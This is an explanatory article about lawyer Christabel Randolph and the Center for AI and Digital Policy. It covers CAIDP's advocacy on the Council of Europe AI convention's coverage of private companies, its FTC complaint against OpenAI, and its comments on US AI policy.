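# Christabel Randolph and the Center for AI and Digital Policy: advocacy on AI regulation and the Council of Europe AI convention

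## Christabel Randolph and the Center for AI and Digital Policy

Christabel Randolph, a lawyer who qualified in Bangladesh, is associate director of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit in Washington, DC. CAIDP wants governments to regulate artificial intelligence through binding law based on human rights, rather than through voluntary principles. It sends written statements to legislatures, regulators and international bodies, ranks countries by their AI policies, and trains people from dozens of countries to do similar work.

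CAIDP has campaigned for a treaty on AI at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states. It has also pressed the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, to act on AI products. Randolph runs the American side of CAIDP's work. Much of what CAIDP publishes names only the organisation or its two leaders, Marc Rotenberg and Merve Hickok, so it is often hard to tell what Randolph contributed.

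### Career before CAIDP

Randolph is an Advocate of the Supreme Court of Bangladesh. Before CAIDP, she worked in South Asia and the Middle East, in private practice and for multinational companies, the World Health Organization and the International Development Law Organization, an intergovernmental body that helps countries strengthen their legal systems. This work history comes from a short biography that CAIDP published with its fall 2023 team and has reused with few changes since. The contributor page *Christabel Randolph* at Tech Policy Press lists leadership positions across a wider area, the Asia-Pacific and the Middle East. Neither biography names the companies or gives a year.

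Her biographies also differ on how long she has been a lawyer. MIT Technology Review's *Christabel Randolph*, an undated speaker biography, lists more than ten years. *Christabel Randolph* from the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, lists more than twelve. The Sedona text is otherwise almost the same but adds an appearance at MIT's EmTech Digital conference, so it is probably later. It is also undated, but even if it was written in 2026, her career began by about 2014.

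Randolph has degrees from the University of Dhaka, the universities of Rotterdam, Bologna and Hamburg, and Georgetown Law in Washington, according to Tech Policy Press. She took a master's in law and economics as an Erasmus Mundus scholar. That European Union scheme funds degrees that several universities teach jointly, so her three European universities may have been part of one programme. By fall 2023 she had also finished an LL.M. (a master's degree for people who already have a law degree) in technology law and policy at Georgetown.

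She was also a Public Interest Technology Fellow at Georgetown, where she researched and wrote about the geopolitics of emerging technology. The Sedona Conference and MIT Technology Review mention the fellowship without dating it, and CAIDP leaves it out, so she may have held it during or after her LL.M. CAIDP's *Spring 2026 Research Group* mentions her admission to the New York Bar, but CAIDP's spring 2025 biography does not, which suggests that she was admitted in between.

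### From law fellow to associate director

Randolph trained at CAIDP and holds its advanced certificate in AI policy. The fall 2023 team page lists her without a title, just below the three directors. CAIDP's *Spring 2024 Research Group* lists her as coordinator of the Legal Group, which works on US law. Her undated MIT Technology Review biography describes her as a law fellow who leads that group, so she probably held that title before her present one. CAIDP's spring 2025 page lists her as associate director, but CAIDP edits these pages after the term in the heading (the spring 2026 page includes a Legal Group for that summer), so the promotion may have come somewhat later. She has the same title in CAIDP's *Fall 2025 Research Group* and in AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Christabel Randolph*, which lists her on a June 2026 conference panel about the patchwork of US AI rules.

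Her title has changed more than her main job, which is to oversee the Legal Group and coordinate CAIDP's statements to congressional committees and federal agencies. In March 2025 alone, by its own list, CAIDP wrote to two House committees, a Senate committee, the White House science office and the federal consumer finance regulator, on subjects from the power consumption of data centres to identity theft.

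Most of the people who produce this work are students. In spring 2024 the Legal Group had five law clerks, all LL.M. candidates, and one undergraduate intern from MIT. The summer 2026 group has twelve members. Two are at law school, and most are undergraduates in subjects such as economics, computer science and public policy. Randolph therefore supervises and teaches as much as she advocates, and she may well be the group's most experienced lawyer on technical legal questions.

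Tech Policy Press also credits her with leading CAIDP's efforts to have the FTC set guardrails for AI services, but gives no dates. The best-known of those efforts began with a complaint about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which CAIDP filed on 30 March 2023 (*In the Matter of OpenAI*, 2023), some months before the fall 2023 team page. She may therefore have led the later work with the FTC without having helped with the first filing.

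Randolph also supervises "The Public Voice in AI", a project that CAIDP runs with the Yale Tech Policy Center. The Sedona Conference and MIT Technology Review both mention the project, but neither explains what it produces or when it started. CAIDP uses the term "public voice opportunity" for an occasion when a government or international body invites outside views, and it describes its statements as closely aligned with its work to promote the public voice in AI policy. The project's name suggests that it concerns this kind of public participation.

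### The organisation

Rotenberg, a lawyer who teaches privacy law and AI at Georgetown, founded CAIDP and is its executive director. Hickok, who lectures on data ethics at the University of Michigan, is president and policy director. She also holds expert positions with UNESCO, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries that issues widely used AI principles) and the Council of Europe, three of the bodies CAIDP tries to influence. Both sit on CAIDP's fourteen-member board, alongside the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Anu Bradford.

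CAIDP dates from 2021 and gained charitable status under US tax law on 20 December of that year. It openly takes a side. Its stated goals include supporting new legal frameworks, and it names the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention.

CAIDP has a modest budget. In 2024 it received $924,220, nearly all of it from contributions, and spent $552,163, according to Siviq, a site that republishes the tax filings of US non-profits. It had four employees that year. Hickok earned $79,000 and Rotenberg $76,500 for full-time work, and CAIDP spent a further $120,780 on fellowships. It also opened an office in Brussels. Its donors include Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the Omidyar Network, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the security expert Bruce Schneier, as well as two of its own board members. No large AI company is on the donor list, although two donors are anonymous.

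CAIDP has received the top transparency seal from Candid, which collects data on non-profits, every year from 2023 to 2026. Charity Navigator's *Caidp* gives the organization full marks for its financial statements and for having no diversion of assets, but zero for lacking a records retention policy and for not posting its tax form online. Neither rating measures whether CAIDP's advocacy works.

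A budget of this size helps explain why trainees do so much of the work. They train in the AI Policy Clinic, a certificate course in research, writing and analysis. Students follow AI policy news, assess what individual countries are doing and draft statements to governments. They must also sign a statement of professional ethics. In fall 2023 the research group had at least 162 participants from 61 countries. More than half of the participants came from Asia and Africa, and eighteen graduates returned to lead teams. Some go on to the Policy Group, whose teams each follow an institution or region: the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and G20, the OECD, the UN and UNESCO, and what CAIDP calls the global majority.

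Clinic research also goes into the AI and Democratic Values Index, CAIDP's yearly comparison of national AI policies and practices. The 2024 edition rated and ranked 80 countries. A graduate quoted on CAIDP's community page, who was a named researcher on the 2027 edition, says the Index covers more than 120. CAIDP also uses the Index for advocacy. For example, its campaign for a ban on facial surveillance grew out of research for the Index. It is unclear how much of CAIDP's effort goes into the Index, because its 2024 accounts assign the same amount, $140,406, to each of the Index, the clinic and its advice for governments.

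### How a statement comes about

CAIDP submits comments when a public body requests them, and also writes unprompted when it thinks an issue needs attention. Clinic participants do some of the drafting. A Policy Group coordinator has managed the workflow and reviewed the texts for submissions to other countries, while Randolph coordinates submissions to Congress and the federal agencies. It is unclear from CAIDP's descriptions of these jobs who approves the final version.

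A typical example is CAIDP's March 2023 statement to the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that advises the US president (CAIDP, 2023). CAIDP recommended, among other things, that the White House budget office move ahead with rules for federal agencies' own use of AI and that the committee adopt the recommendations of CAIDP's report on AI and democratic values. It also asked for an open process and a chance to comment on the committee's draft advice. Procedural requests like these are easy for officials to grant, and they give CAIDP another opportunity to comment later.

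In its list of statements, CAIDP usually names only itself. Occasionally it adds a team, as with comments to an OECD expert group in June 2025, or a partner, as with a submission to the California Assembly with the Transparency Coalition. Individual names appear mainly for testimony, such as Hickok's before a House committee in March 2023. As coordinator, Randolph probably worked on most of the recent American statements, but that role alone does not make her the author of those without her signature or byline.

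### What a comment to a US agency can do

The force of a comment depends on when it arrives. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies work, an agency that wants to make a binding rule must normally publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them. It need not agree with the comments, but if it does not respond to a serious objection, a court may strike down the rule for that reason. Even a small organisation can therefore oblige an agency to answer. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington group that Rotenberg used to lead, says it has filed such comments since 1997.

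An agency issues a request for information before it has proposed anything, and it has no duty to reply to the responses. The White House science office announced one on 6 February 2025 to gather ideas for a national AI Action Plan. CAIDP's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) set out ten recommendations and gave other people advice on how to comment. CAIDP submitted its own response on 15 March, the deadline. Just Security reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Business Roundtable, a lobby of chief executives, also responded. The plan came out on 23 July. *AI in every home*, an analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, classes it as an advisory document. Someone whose idea reached the final text had therefore influenced the government's stated intentions but had not created an enforceable rule.

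A complaint to the FTC, by contrast, is a request for the agency to investigate a particular company, and the agency can decline. Statements to congressional committees have no procedural force, though a committee can include them in a hearing record.

### The Council of Europe and its treaties

The Council of Europe is older than the European Union and separate from it, though the two are easy to confuse. Its name is even easier to confuse with that of the European Council, the EU body in which heads of government meet. Its 46 members include all 27 EU states and others such as the United Kingdom, Türkiye and Ukraine. The Council of Europe drafts treaties, which each state is free to join or not, and a treaty takes effect inside a country through that country's own law. It cannot pass laws that bind companies directly, as the EU did with the EU AI Act. It is best known for the European Convention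 on Human Rights and the court in Strasbourg that applies it. That court does not hear cases under the AI treaty.

Formally, the treaty is a framework convention on AI and "Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law". A framework convention sets general duties and lets each state choose how to meet them, for instance through a new statute, an existing one or an administrative measure. This makes agreement easier among countries with different legal systems, but two states can both comply and still give people quite different protection. The wording of the general duties therefore matters a great deal to groups like CAIDP.

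To join a treaty, a government usually signs it to show that it intends to join, then ratifies it, normally after parliamentary approval, to accept it as binding once it is in force. The AI convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024 at a meeting of justice ministers in Vilnius. Countries outside Europe may also join, and CAIDP announced a year later that Uruguay had signed. Because a government can sign and then delay ratification for years, CAIDP writes to governments asking them to do both. The convention also lets each state choose how to deal with private companies, a compromise that CAIDP had campaigned against.

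## Should the Council of Europe AI convention bind private companies?

The first drafts of the convention covered companies as well as public bodies. The version that ministers adopted on 17 May 2024 applies in full only to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other companies, each state must address the risks but may decide how. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) traces this change through the published drafts and concludes that it lowered the level of protection. CAIDP and the EU's negotiators had opposed the change, while the United States and several of its allies would not sign without it.

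### The case for covering companies by default

In the week the talks ended, Hickok and John Shattuck, who teaches diplomacy at Tufts University, made CAIDP's case in *Time for An International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that the problems with AI are clearest in the private sector, where systems for hiring, credit and insurance reproduce bias. They accepted that some countries outside Europe might struggle with a broad treaty, and suggested giving those countries more time or specific exceptions instead of narrowing the treaty, which would lower the standard for everyone. The United States, for instance, could join a comprehensive treaty and take a derogation (an exemption from particular duties) when it ratified.

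They also pointed out that the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan had endorsed the OECD's AI principles, which do not distinguish between public and private systems. But those principles are voluntary, so endorsing them did not commit a government to passing a law.

The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU's 27 states, also wanted the convention to cover companies unless a state opted out. National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* reports that the Commission offered an opt-out with a time limit. The Commission believed that AI can threaten human rights whether a government or a company uses it, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a Global Public Policy Institute report that draws on interviews about the negotiations. The opt-out was also consistent with the EU AI Act, which regulates companies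 directly and which the EU was finishing at the same time.

### The case for letting each state choose

The United States took part as an observer without a vote, but it had influence because European governments wanted it, as the home of the leading AI companies, to join the treaty. US negotiators said from the start that they could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI. Congress had not settled on a general AI law, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied mostly to federal agencies, so his administration had little authority to make promises about private companies. The administration wanted an opt-in, under which the convention would cover companies only if their government chose to include them. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the opt-in. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* adds Israel to the group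 and reports that all five countries threatened not to sign if the treaty covered companies.

Some EU states supported flexibility too. Hoxtell lists Germany, France and Spain among those that preferred a treaty with many members to a more ambitious one with few.

American trade associations were more hostile to the treaty. In the *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024), the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) and two other groups urged Secretary of State Antony Blinken to reject binding standards for industry. They argued that such standards would hand American regulatory authority to an unelected European body while Congress was still debating its own approach and state legislatures were considering more than 170 AI bills. They also expected discrimination against American companies, citing the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms,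 under which five of the six companies singled out were American.

The first argument is overstated, because the United States would have had to ratify the treaty and would then have written its own rules. But ratification would have committed the country to regulating companies before Congress had agreed how to do so.

The companies that attended the talks, including Meta, Microsoft and IBM, were less worried. Hoxtell found that they said little and that their attendance fell after the July 2023 draft. By then they expected the treaty to create no new direct duties for them.

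### The civil society campaign

The campaign began in January 2023, when the Committee on AI (CAI), which was negotiating the treaty, closed its drafting group to civil society. CAIDP, AlgorithmWatch, Global Partners Digital and Fair Trials objected on 17 January in a joint statement, which is listed in the chronology in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). Officials told Hoxtell that a group made up only of states would work faster and speak more openly, because negotiating positions had been leaking. Civil society groups could still comment on drafts and speak at plenary meetings, but they had little time to do so and were absent when governments settled the wording.

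The July 2023 draft dropped the language that covered both public and private actors. It also dropped several rights, including a right to human review.

In a September 2023 statement that CAIDP publicised, civil society groups asked for the treaty either to omit national security or to mention it only as a ground for restricting rights, where the law clearly allows this and the restriction is necessary and proportionate. The two main negotiators' positions on this issue were the reverse of their positions on companies. According to Hoxtell, the United States wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that countries such as China could not join without accepting limits on their security agencies. The Commission had no mandate from EU governments to include it and insisted on an exemption. The EU therefore supported CAIDP and its allies on covering companies but opposed them on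 security.

They also found some support in Congress. In a letter published in October 2023 by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2023), seven members asked Blinken to back a treaty that covered both the public and private sectors and to support full participation by civil society. The letter cited press reports that the American delegation had asked to exclude private companies.

On 23 January 2024, as a plenary meeting opened, CAIDP asked the public to support a citizens' declaration on the negotiations. It had also written to Blinken opposing a carve-out for companies. SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts* describes the trade associations' letter of 24 January as a response to CAIDP's letter. The plenary ended in stalemate.

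In March, shortly before the final meeting, CAIDP and three partners launched ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024). It asked negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally and to leave out blanket exemptions for national security or defence. Hickok and Shattuck count more than a hundred organisations that supported these demands. On 11 March the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned that limiting the treaty to public authorities and their contractors would contradict its purpose. The Supervisor also thought the provisions were so general that states would apply them differently, and criticised the lack of clear prohibitions.

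Governments reached their compromise a few days later. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic politician who had followed the talks for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, writes in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the drafting group produced the compromise at the very end, too late for the plenary to debate it properly. The Assembly must give an opinion on a treaty before ministers adopt it.

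The Assembly (PACE) approved its opinion unanimously in April. It welcomed the treaty but called the separate approach to private companies "a significant loophole". Its main legal argument was that the European Court of Human Rights already requires states to protect people from abuses by private actors. The Assembly did not propose an amendment on companies because Ævarsdóttir thought it unrealistic to reopen the negotiations on that point. Instead, it asked member states to choose full coverage when they ratified. It also proposed narrower exemptions for security and defence, but the ministers adopted the treaty with both exemptions unchanged.

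The campaign had more success with other provisions. Hoxtell credits civil society groups with the requirement that states assess AI's impact on human rights, and with a condition that exempt security activities respect international law. CAIDP's influence cannot be separated from that of its partners.

### Randolph's part

Randolph's role is documented in only one sentence, in Rotenberg (2025), *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, which introduced the treaty to readers of the law journal *International Legal Materials*. Rotenberg credited Hickok, Afi Blackshear and Randolph with contributing to CAIDP's work on the treaty but did not say what each of them did. He took part in the drafting as a member of the CAI and of the expert group that preceded it.

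CAIDP first listed Randolph on its team in fall 2023, so she probably had no part in the January 2023 protest. By spring 2024 she was coordinating its work on US law, so she may have contributed to the letter to Blinken, but this is a guess based on her job.

### What Article 3 requires

Article 3(1)(a) requires each state to apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors acting on their behalf. The Explanatory Report, which the negotiators published with the convention, counts contractors and private providers of public services among these private actors. The duty covers the whole life of a system, from design to retirement.

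Paragraph 1(b) deals with all other private actors. Each state must "address risks and impacts" from their AI activities in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It must also make an Article 3 declaration, either when it signs or when it ratifies, and choose between two methods:

- It can apply Chapters II to VI to companies. These are the main chapters, and they contain the principles (such as transparency and non-discrimination), the remedies and the rules on assessing risk.
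- It can take "other appropriate measures".

A state can change its declaration at any time, but neither option allows it to reduce its existing human rights obligations. According to the Explanatory Report, a state must do more than acknowledge the risks, but it may use administrative or even voluntary measures instead of passing a new law. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to distinguish legally because both give the state so much discretion.

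Paragraph 2 lets a state exempt AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. Ævarsdóttir objected that this understanding does not change the nature of the exemption, and that states do not have to report how they use it.

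Paragraph 3 excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Paragraph 4 excludes national defence without any such condition.

### An example: one hiring algorithm, four employers

Suppose the convention is in force and a country has joined it. A company there sells software for ranking job applicants, and the software ranks women below equally qualified men.

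If a tax office uses the software, the state must apply the whole convention. It must assess the risk of discrimination and act to prevent it. It must also ensure that a rejected applicant can get enough information to challenge the decision and has somewhere to complain. The applicant would rely on her own country's law, because the treaty places duties on states and gives her no direct claim against the tax office.

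If the tax office pays a recruitment firm to run the software, the same duties apply, because the firm is acting on behalf of a public authority. Governments and companies may still dispute who counts as acting on an authority's behalf. A commercial job site where the tax office only advertises, for example, might not.

Now suppose that a supermarket chain uses the software. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's main chapters to companies. A government that does this would have to secure similar protections against the supermarket, so the applicant should be in roughly the same position as if she had applied to the tax office.

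Ukraine has chosen other measures. Such a state must still address biased hiring, but it might rely on an existing discrimination law, official guidance or a voluntary code for employers. A job applicant ranked by software could perhaps sue for discrimination, but she would first need to know how it had ranked her, and paragraph 1(b) does not guarantee her that information. The government would have to report on its measures within two years to the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of member governments that oversees the treaty. The Conference could recommend improvements but not impose them.

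The exemptions would put some employers outside the treaty entirely. A state could probably exempt an intelligence service that used the software to screen recruits, and the defence exclusion would probably cover the armed forces. The treaty also would not cover the developer's laboratory tests, at least until the developer tried the software on real applicants.

### Did the compromise weaken the treaty or make it possible?

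The drafts show that the treaty became weaker, but not which governments were responsible. Drafting sessions were confidential and states' positions remain unpublished, as Stoyanova notes. The evidence for American pressure comes from interviews and press reports, though these agree with one another. Negotiators also weakened the treaty on issues other than whether it covers companies, removing the first drafts' bans on AI systems with unacceptable risks early on.

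The Council of Europe could have brought the treaty into force without the United States, since its own members could easily have supplied the five ratifications required. It needed the compromise to attract a wide membership. All five countries that had reportedly threatened to stay out went on to sign. EU governments could also accept a weaker text with little loss of protection for their own residents, because the EU AI Act would regulate companies in the EU regardless of the treaty.

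An opt-out might have had much the same effect on American companies as the final text, since the United States would presumably have used it. Ævarsdóttir was willing to accept an opt-out if states that used it still had to address the risks from companies, which is close to what "other appropriate measures" now means. The main difference is that under an opt-out, a government with no strong view would have covered companies automatically, so the compromise probably matters most in countries that never asked for it. A government that wanted to exempt companies would also have had to say so openly. Hoxtell observes that the final wording spared the United States the embarrassment of publicly exempting companies from a human rights treaty.

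The declarations offer a first test, but Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, lists only three. Norway and the EU chose to apply the main chapters to companies. The EU will do so through the EU AI Act, so its declaration adds little to what companies there already have to do. Ukraine's declaration repeats the treaty's wording and names no measures. The other 18 signatories don't have to make a declaration until they ratify.

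None of the five countries that insisted on flexibility has ratified the treaty. So far the compromise has produced signatures from them but no binding commitments, even for their public sectors. A stricter treaty might not have done better, but the wide membership that was supposed to justify the weaker text does not yet exist.

### Ratification and current status

After ministers adopted the treaty, CAIDP began asking governments to sign and ratify it, although it had opposed the treaty's scope. Rotenberg's article describes the treaty as covering the private sector, with two ways for states to comply, and cites endorsements from the International Bar Association and from Stuart Russell, who sits on CAIDP's board. The change of approach makes sense because a state that ratifies takes on duties for its public sector and can still choose full coverage for companies. It is unclear whether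 CAIDP's letters have persuaded any government to sign.

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău, Moldova, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. The European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Besides its declaration on companies, the EU declared that the convention will apply wherever the EU's own treaties do.

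The United States signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature. The State Department praised it then as a baseline for how governments use AI, which matched the American position in the talks. CAIDP later urged ratification in its comments on the AI Action Plan, but the United States has neither ratified the treaty nor made an Article 3 declaration. Hoxtell considers ratification under President Trump highly unlikely. Rotenberg expected the American decision to influence the other observer states, as it had with the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty.

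The convention is not yet in force. In October 2026 the Dutch record listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. Some counts are higher because they include each EU country separately. Rotenberg, for example, counted 37 in January 2025, when the official record had 11.

The convention needs four more ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The fifteen members that have signed in their own right are all outside the EU, so the decisive ratifications will probably come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or the United Kingdom. Until then, the Conference of the Parties cannot meet, and no state has to report on what it is doing about private companies.

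## What CAIDP has asked US agencies to do about AI

CAIDP's best-known filing with a US agency is its complaint about OpenAI, which it sent to the FTC on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. CAIDP asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and to stop further commercial releases of the company's GPT models. Six people signed the complaint, with Rotenberg and Hickok first and Randolph last, as a research assistant. She was therefore working with CAIDP on the case months before its fall 2023 team page listed her, but it is unclear which parts of the complaint she researched or wrote.

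### The case against OpenAI

The United States had no general AI law, so CAIDP relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that matters to consumers and is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to them or to competition.

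CAIDP argued that GPT-4's false answers, usually called hallucinations, amount to deception. People find them hard to spot because the model writes fluently and is often right. CAIDP also cited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who suspected that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on questions from the model's training data, which would have made its published scores misleading.

The point about test scores fits the law better than the point about wrong answers. Test scores are a company's claims about its own product, and the FTC had recently called unsupported claims about AI products its "bread and butter". A chatbot's wrong answer about history is not obviously a claim by OpenAI, which had also warned publicly that its models produce made-up information.

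CAIDP built much of its case on OpenAI's own warnings. In the GPT-4 system card, which describes the model's risks and safety testing, OpenAI acknowledged that the model could reproduce demeaning stereotypes, make parts of a cyberattack cheaper and produce convincing false content. CAIDP concluded that OpenAI had released GPT-4 fully aware of the risks. The published warnings help to show unfairness, but they weaken the charge of deception, because it is harder to accuse a company of hiding faults it has published. However, few ordinary users would have read the system card.

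CAIDP cited concerns raised outside OpenAI. Europol, the EU's police agency, had warned that criminals could use ChatGPT to write phishing messages faster and more convincingly. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, feared biased credit scoring and bad financial advice. Senator Michael Bennet had described how researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl and got advice from My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, on lying to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. CAIDP added that OpenAI's system card gave no details of safety checks for children.

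Most of these examples show risks rather than injuries. Some, such as a 2020 study of extremist text from GPT-3, concern other products or earlier models. But the unfairness test covers likely injury, so the FTC would not have needed proof that GPT-4 had harmed someone.

OpenAI required businesses that used its models for medical, financial or legal services to tell consumers about the limitations of AI. CAIDP also argued that a company cannot escape responsibility for known dangers with a disclaimer. It quoted guidance published ten days earlier, in which the FTC wrote that merely warning customers about misuse was "hardly sufficient to deter bad actors" and that companies should build lasting protections into their products.

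CAIDP's argument was weaker on public policy. The FTC may consider "established public policies" when it decides whether a practice is unfair, but they cannot be the main basis for its decision. CAIDP cited two documents as such policies. The OECD's AI principles reflect official policy, since the US government had endorsed them. The Universal Guidelines for AI, published in 2018, had the support of more than 300 experts and 70 organisations, but that support does not make them government policy.

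### What CAIDP wanted the FTC to order

CAIDP asked the FTC to find that the commercial release of GPT-4 broke the law and to halt further commercial deployment of GPT. It also asked for:

- independent assessments before any new release and throughout a product's life
- compliance with the FTC's existing guidance on AI before further deployment
- a public system for reporting incidents involving GPT-4
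- new rules setting minimum standards for all generative AI products.

The FTC had imposed severe remedies on technology companies before. In 2021 it required the developer of a photo app to delete facial recognition models as well as users' photos, and in 2022 it made another company destroy algorithms derived from children's data. Those settlements concerned specific misuse of personal data, so halting a whole line of products because of their general risks would have gone much further.

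CAIDP's request for new rules was broader, because the rules would have applied to OpenAI's competitors too. Granting it would also have taken longer, because the FTC would first have had to seek public comment on them.

### The FTC investigation

At first the FTC did not respond. CAIDP complained to the agency that it had not even acknowledged the filing, in a statement reproduced on CAIDP's page about the case (CAIDP, 2023). On 10 July 2023, CAIDP submitted a supplement with new evidence. Soon afterwards, *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI.

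CAIDP calls this the investigation it had requested and points out that the FTC's questions closely matched the issues in its complaint and supplement. The complaint may well have helped, but the FTC was already interested in the subject and had published guidance on chatbots and deepfakes before CAIDP filed. Any consumer protection inquiry into ChatGPT would probably have covered false statements and privacy, so the overlap is weak evidence that CAIDP prompted the investigation.

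That September, CAIDP wrote to the Senate Commerce Committee about the complaint, and on 14 November it sent the FTC a 37-page second supplement. The supplement covered enforcement by agencies abroad, further problems with ChatGPT and commitments that CAIDP believed OpenAI had broken. In an accompanying letter to Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, CAIDP quoted the promise in President Biden's new executive order on AI to enforce existing consumer protection law.

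President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, which removed the presidential commitment CAIDP had cited but did not change the FTC Act. CAIDP's account of the case ends in November 2023, when it urged the FTC to move the investigation forward. The account includes no finding against OpenAI and no order of the kind CAIDP wanted.

Tech Policy Press credits Randolph with leading FTC work. That work probably came after the original complaint, because she signed the complaint only as a research assistant. It may have been the November supplement, since CAIDP was then asking specifically for "safeguards and guardrails" and Randolph was by then listed on its team, but CAIDP names no author for either supplement.

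### Recommendations for the AI Action Plan

By early 2025 CAIDP faced an administration that wanted fewer rules for AI. Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump called for an AI Action Plan to strengthen American dominance in the technology. CAIDP made ten recommendations in response to the White House science office's request for information.

CAIDP recommended that the United States ratify the Council of Europe convention, fully fund the AI Safety Institute, keep the White House budget office's 2024 memo on buying AI, and encourage AI systems that use less energy and data. It also recommended that neither the government nor companies deploy AI systems that are dangerous or that violate privacy, civil liberties or civil rights.

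The remaining four were about how people build and use AI. CAIDP asked for clearly defined human responsibilities, systems that users and experts can understand, documentation that makes inputs and outputs traceable, and transparency in content moderation and in systems that affect Americans' lives.

CAIDP adapted its language to its audience. It appealed to "American values", recommended reading Trump's first-term executive orders, and described the convention as "US-sponsored", although the United States had only been an observer at the talks. It also told other commenters that they were entitled to a "reasoned response", which was too optimistic for a request for information. The science office had promised only to consider comments, and it received more than 10,000, according to Mondaq's *White House Advances Development of New Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025).

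The plan appeared that July, and IAPP lists its three main aims as faster innovation, more AI infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security. CAIDP also wanted innovation and American leadership, but it meant something different by them.

CAIDP wanted the government to fund the AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tests advanced models and develops technical standards. The administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, before the plan came out, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

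CAIDP had asked the government to manage risks, assess performance and hold someone accountable when it buys AI. Alongside the plan, the White House released an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The title suggests that the administration was at least as concerned about the political slant of the models agencies use as about these issues.

The clearest disagreement was over protecting rights. CAIDP wanted limits on what companies could deploy, while the White House used the plan to call for removing "red tape and onerous regulation", including in the states. The White House also told the science office to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations were hindering AI (Federal Register, 2025). The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, strongly supported the plan in its October letter answering that request (Richards, 2025).

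As for the convention, the United States has still not ratified it, despite the plan's emphasis on international leadership.

A resemblance between the plan and someone's recommendations does not show that the recommendations influenced it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, put faster adoption of AI first among the seven priorities in its *Comments to OSTP on Development of AI Action Plan* (2025). That is close to the plan's first aim, but the administration had been committed to faster AI development since January.

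### Procurement, debt and Congress

In most of its other federal filings, CAIDP was responding to questions chosen by agencies or committees. CAIDP does not name Randolph in its list of these filings, so the OpenAI complaint is the strongest evidence of her own involvement in a federal filing.

CAIDP sent comments on responsible AI procurement to the White House budget office on 29 April 2024. The office issued its memo on buying AI later that year. In 2025, CAIDP asked that the memo be kept, which suggests that it was broadly satisfied with the memo, but not that its comments had shaped it.

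The filing on coerced debt took CAIDP further from its usual subjects. Coerced debt is debt taken on in a person's name without that person's real consent, as can happen in an abusive relationship. In *Fair Credit Reporting Act (Regulation V); Identity Theft and Coerced Debt* (2024), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau asked whether its definition of identity theft should include such debts. A petition that prompted the question would let victims have the debts blocked from their credit reports.

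CAIDP commented on 7 March 2025, the deadline. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) was still gathering information before drafting a rule, and it had not moved beyond that stage in its spring agenda, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Spring 2025 Regulatory Agenda*.

In March 2025, CAIDP wrote to the House Energy and Commerce Committee about online harms, and in June it wrote to the House Oversight Committee about the federal government's use of AI. The most consequential issue it addressed that year was a proposal to stop states from regulating AI.

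### Should federal law override state AI laws?

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to Trump's tax bill. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, so the moratorium would have removed many state rules without replacing them.

On 13 May CAIDP urged the National Association of Attorneys General to oppose preemption of both state regulation and state enforcement. Three days later, 40 attorneys general asked Congress to drop the moratorium. KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general* reported that they included Republicans from Ohio, Tennessee and Utah. CAIDP may not have persuaded them, since attorneys general enforce consumer protection law in their states and had their own reasons to object to losing power. The National Conference of State Legislatures and the advocacy group Encode had also written to congressional leaders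 on 13 May.

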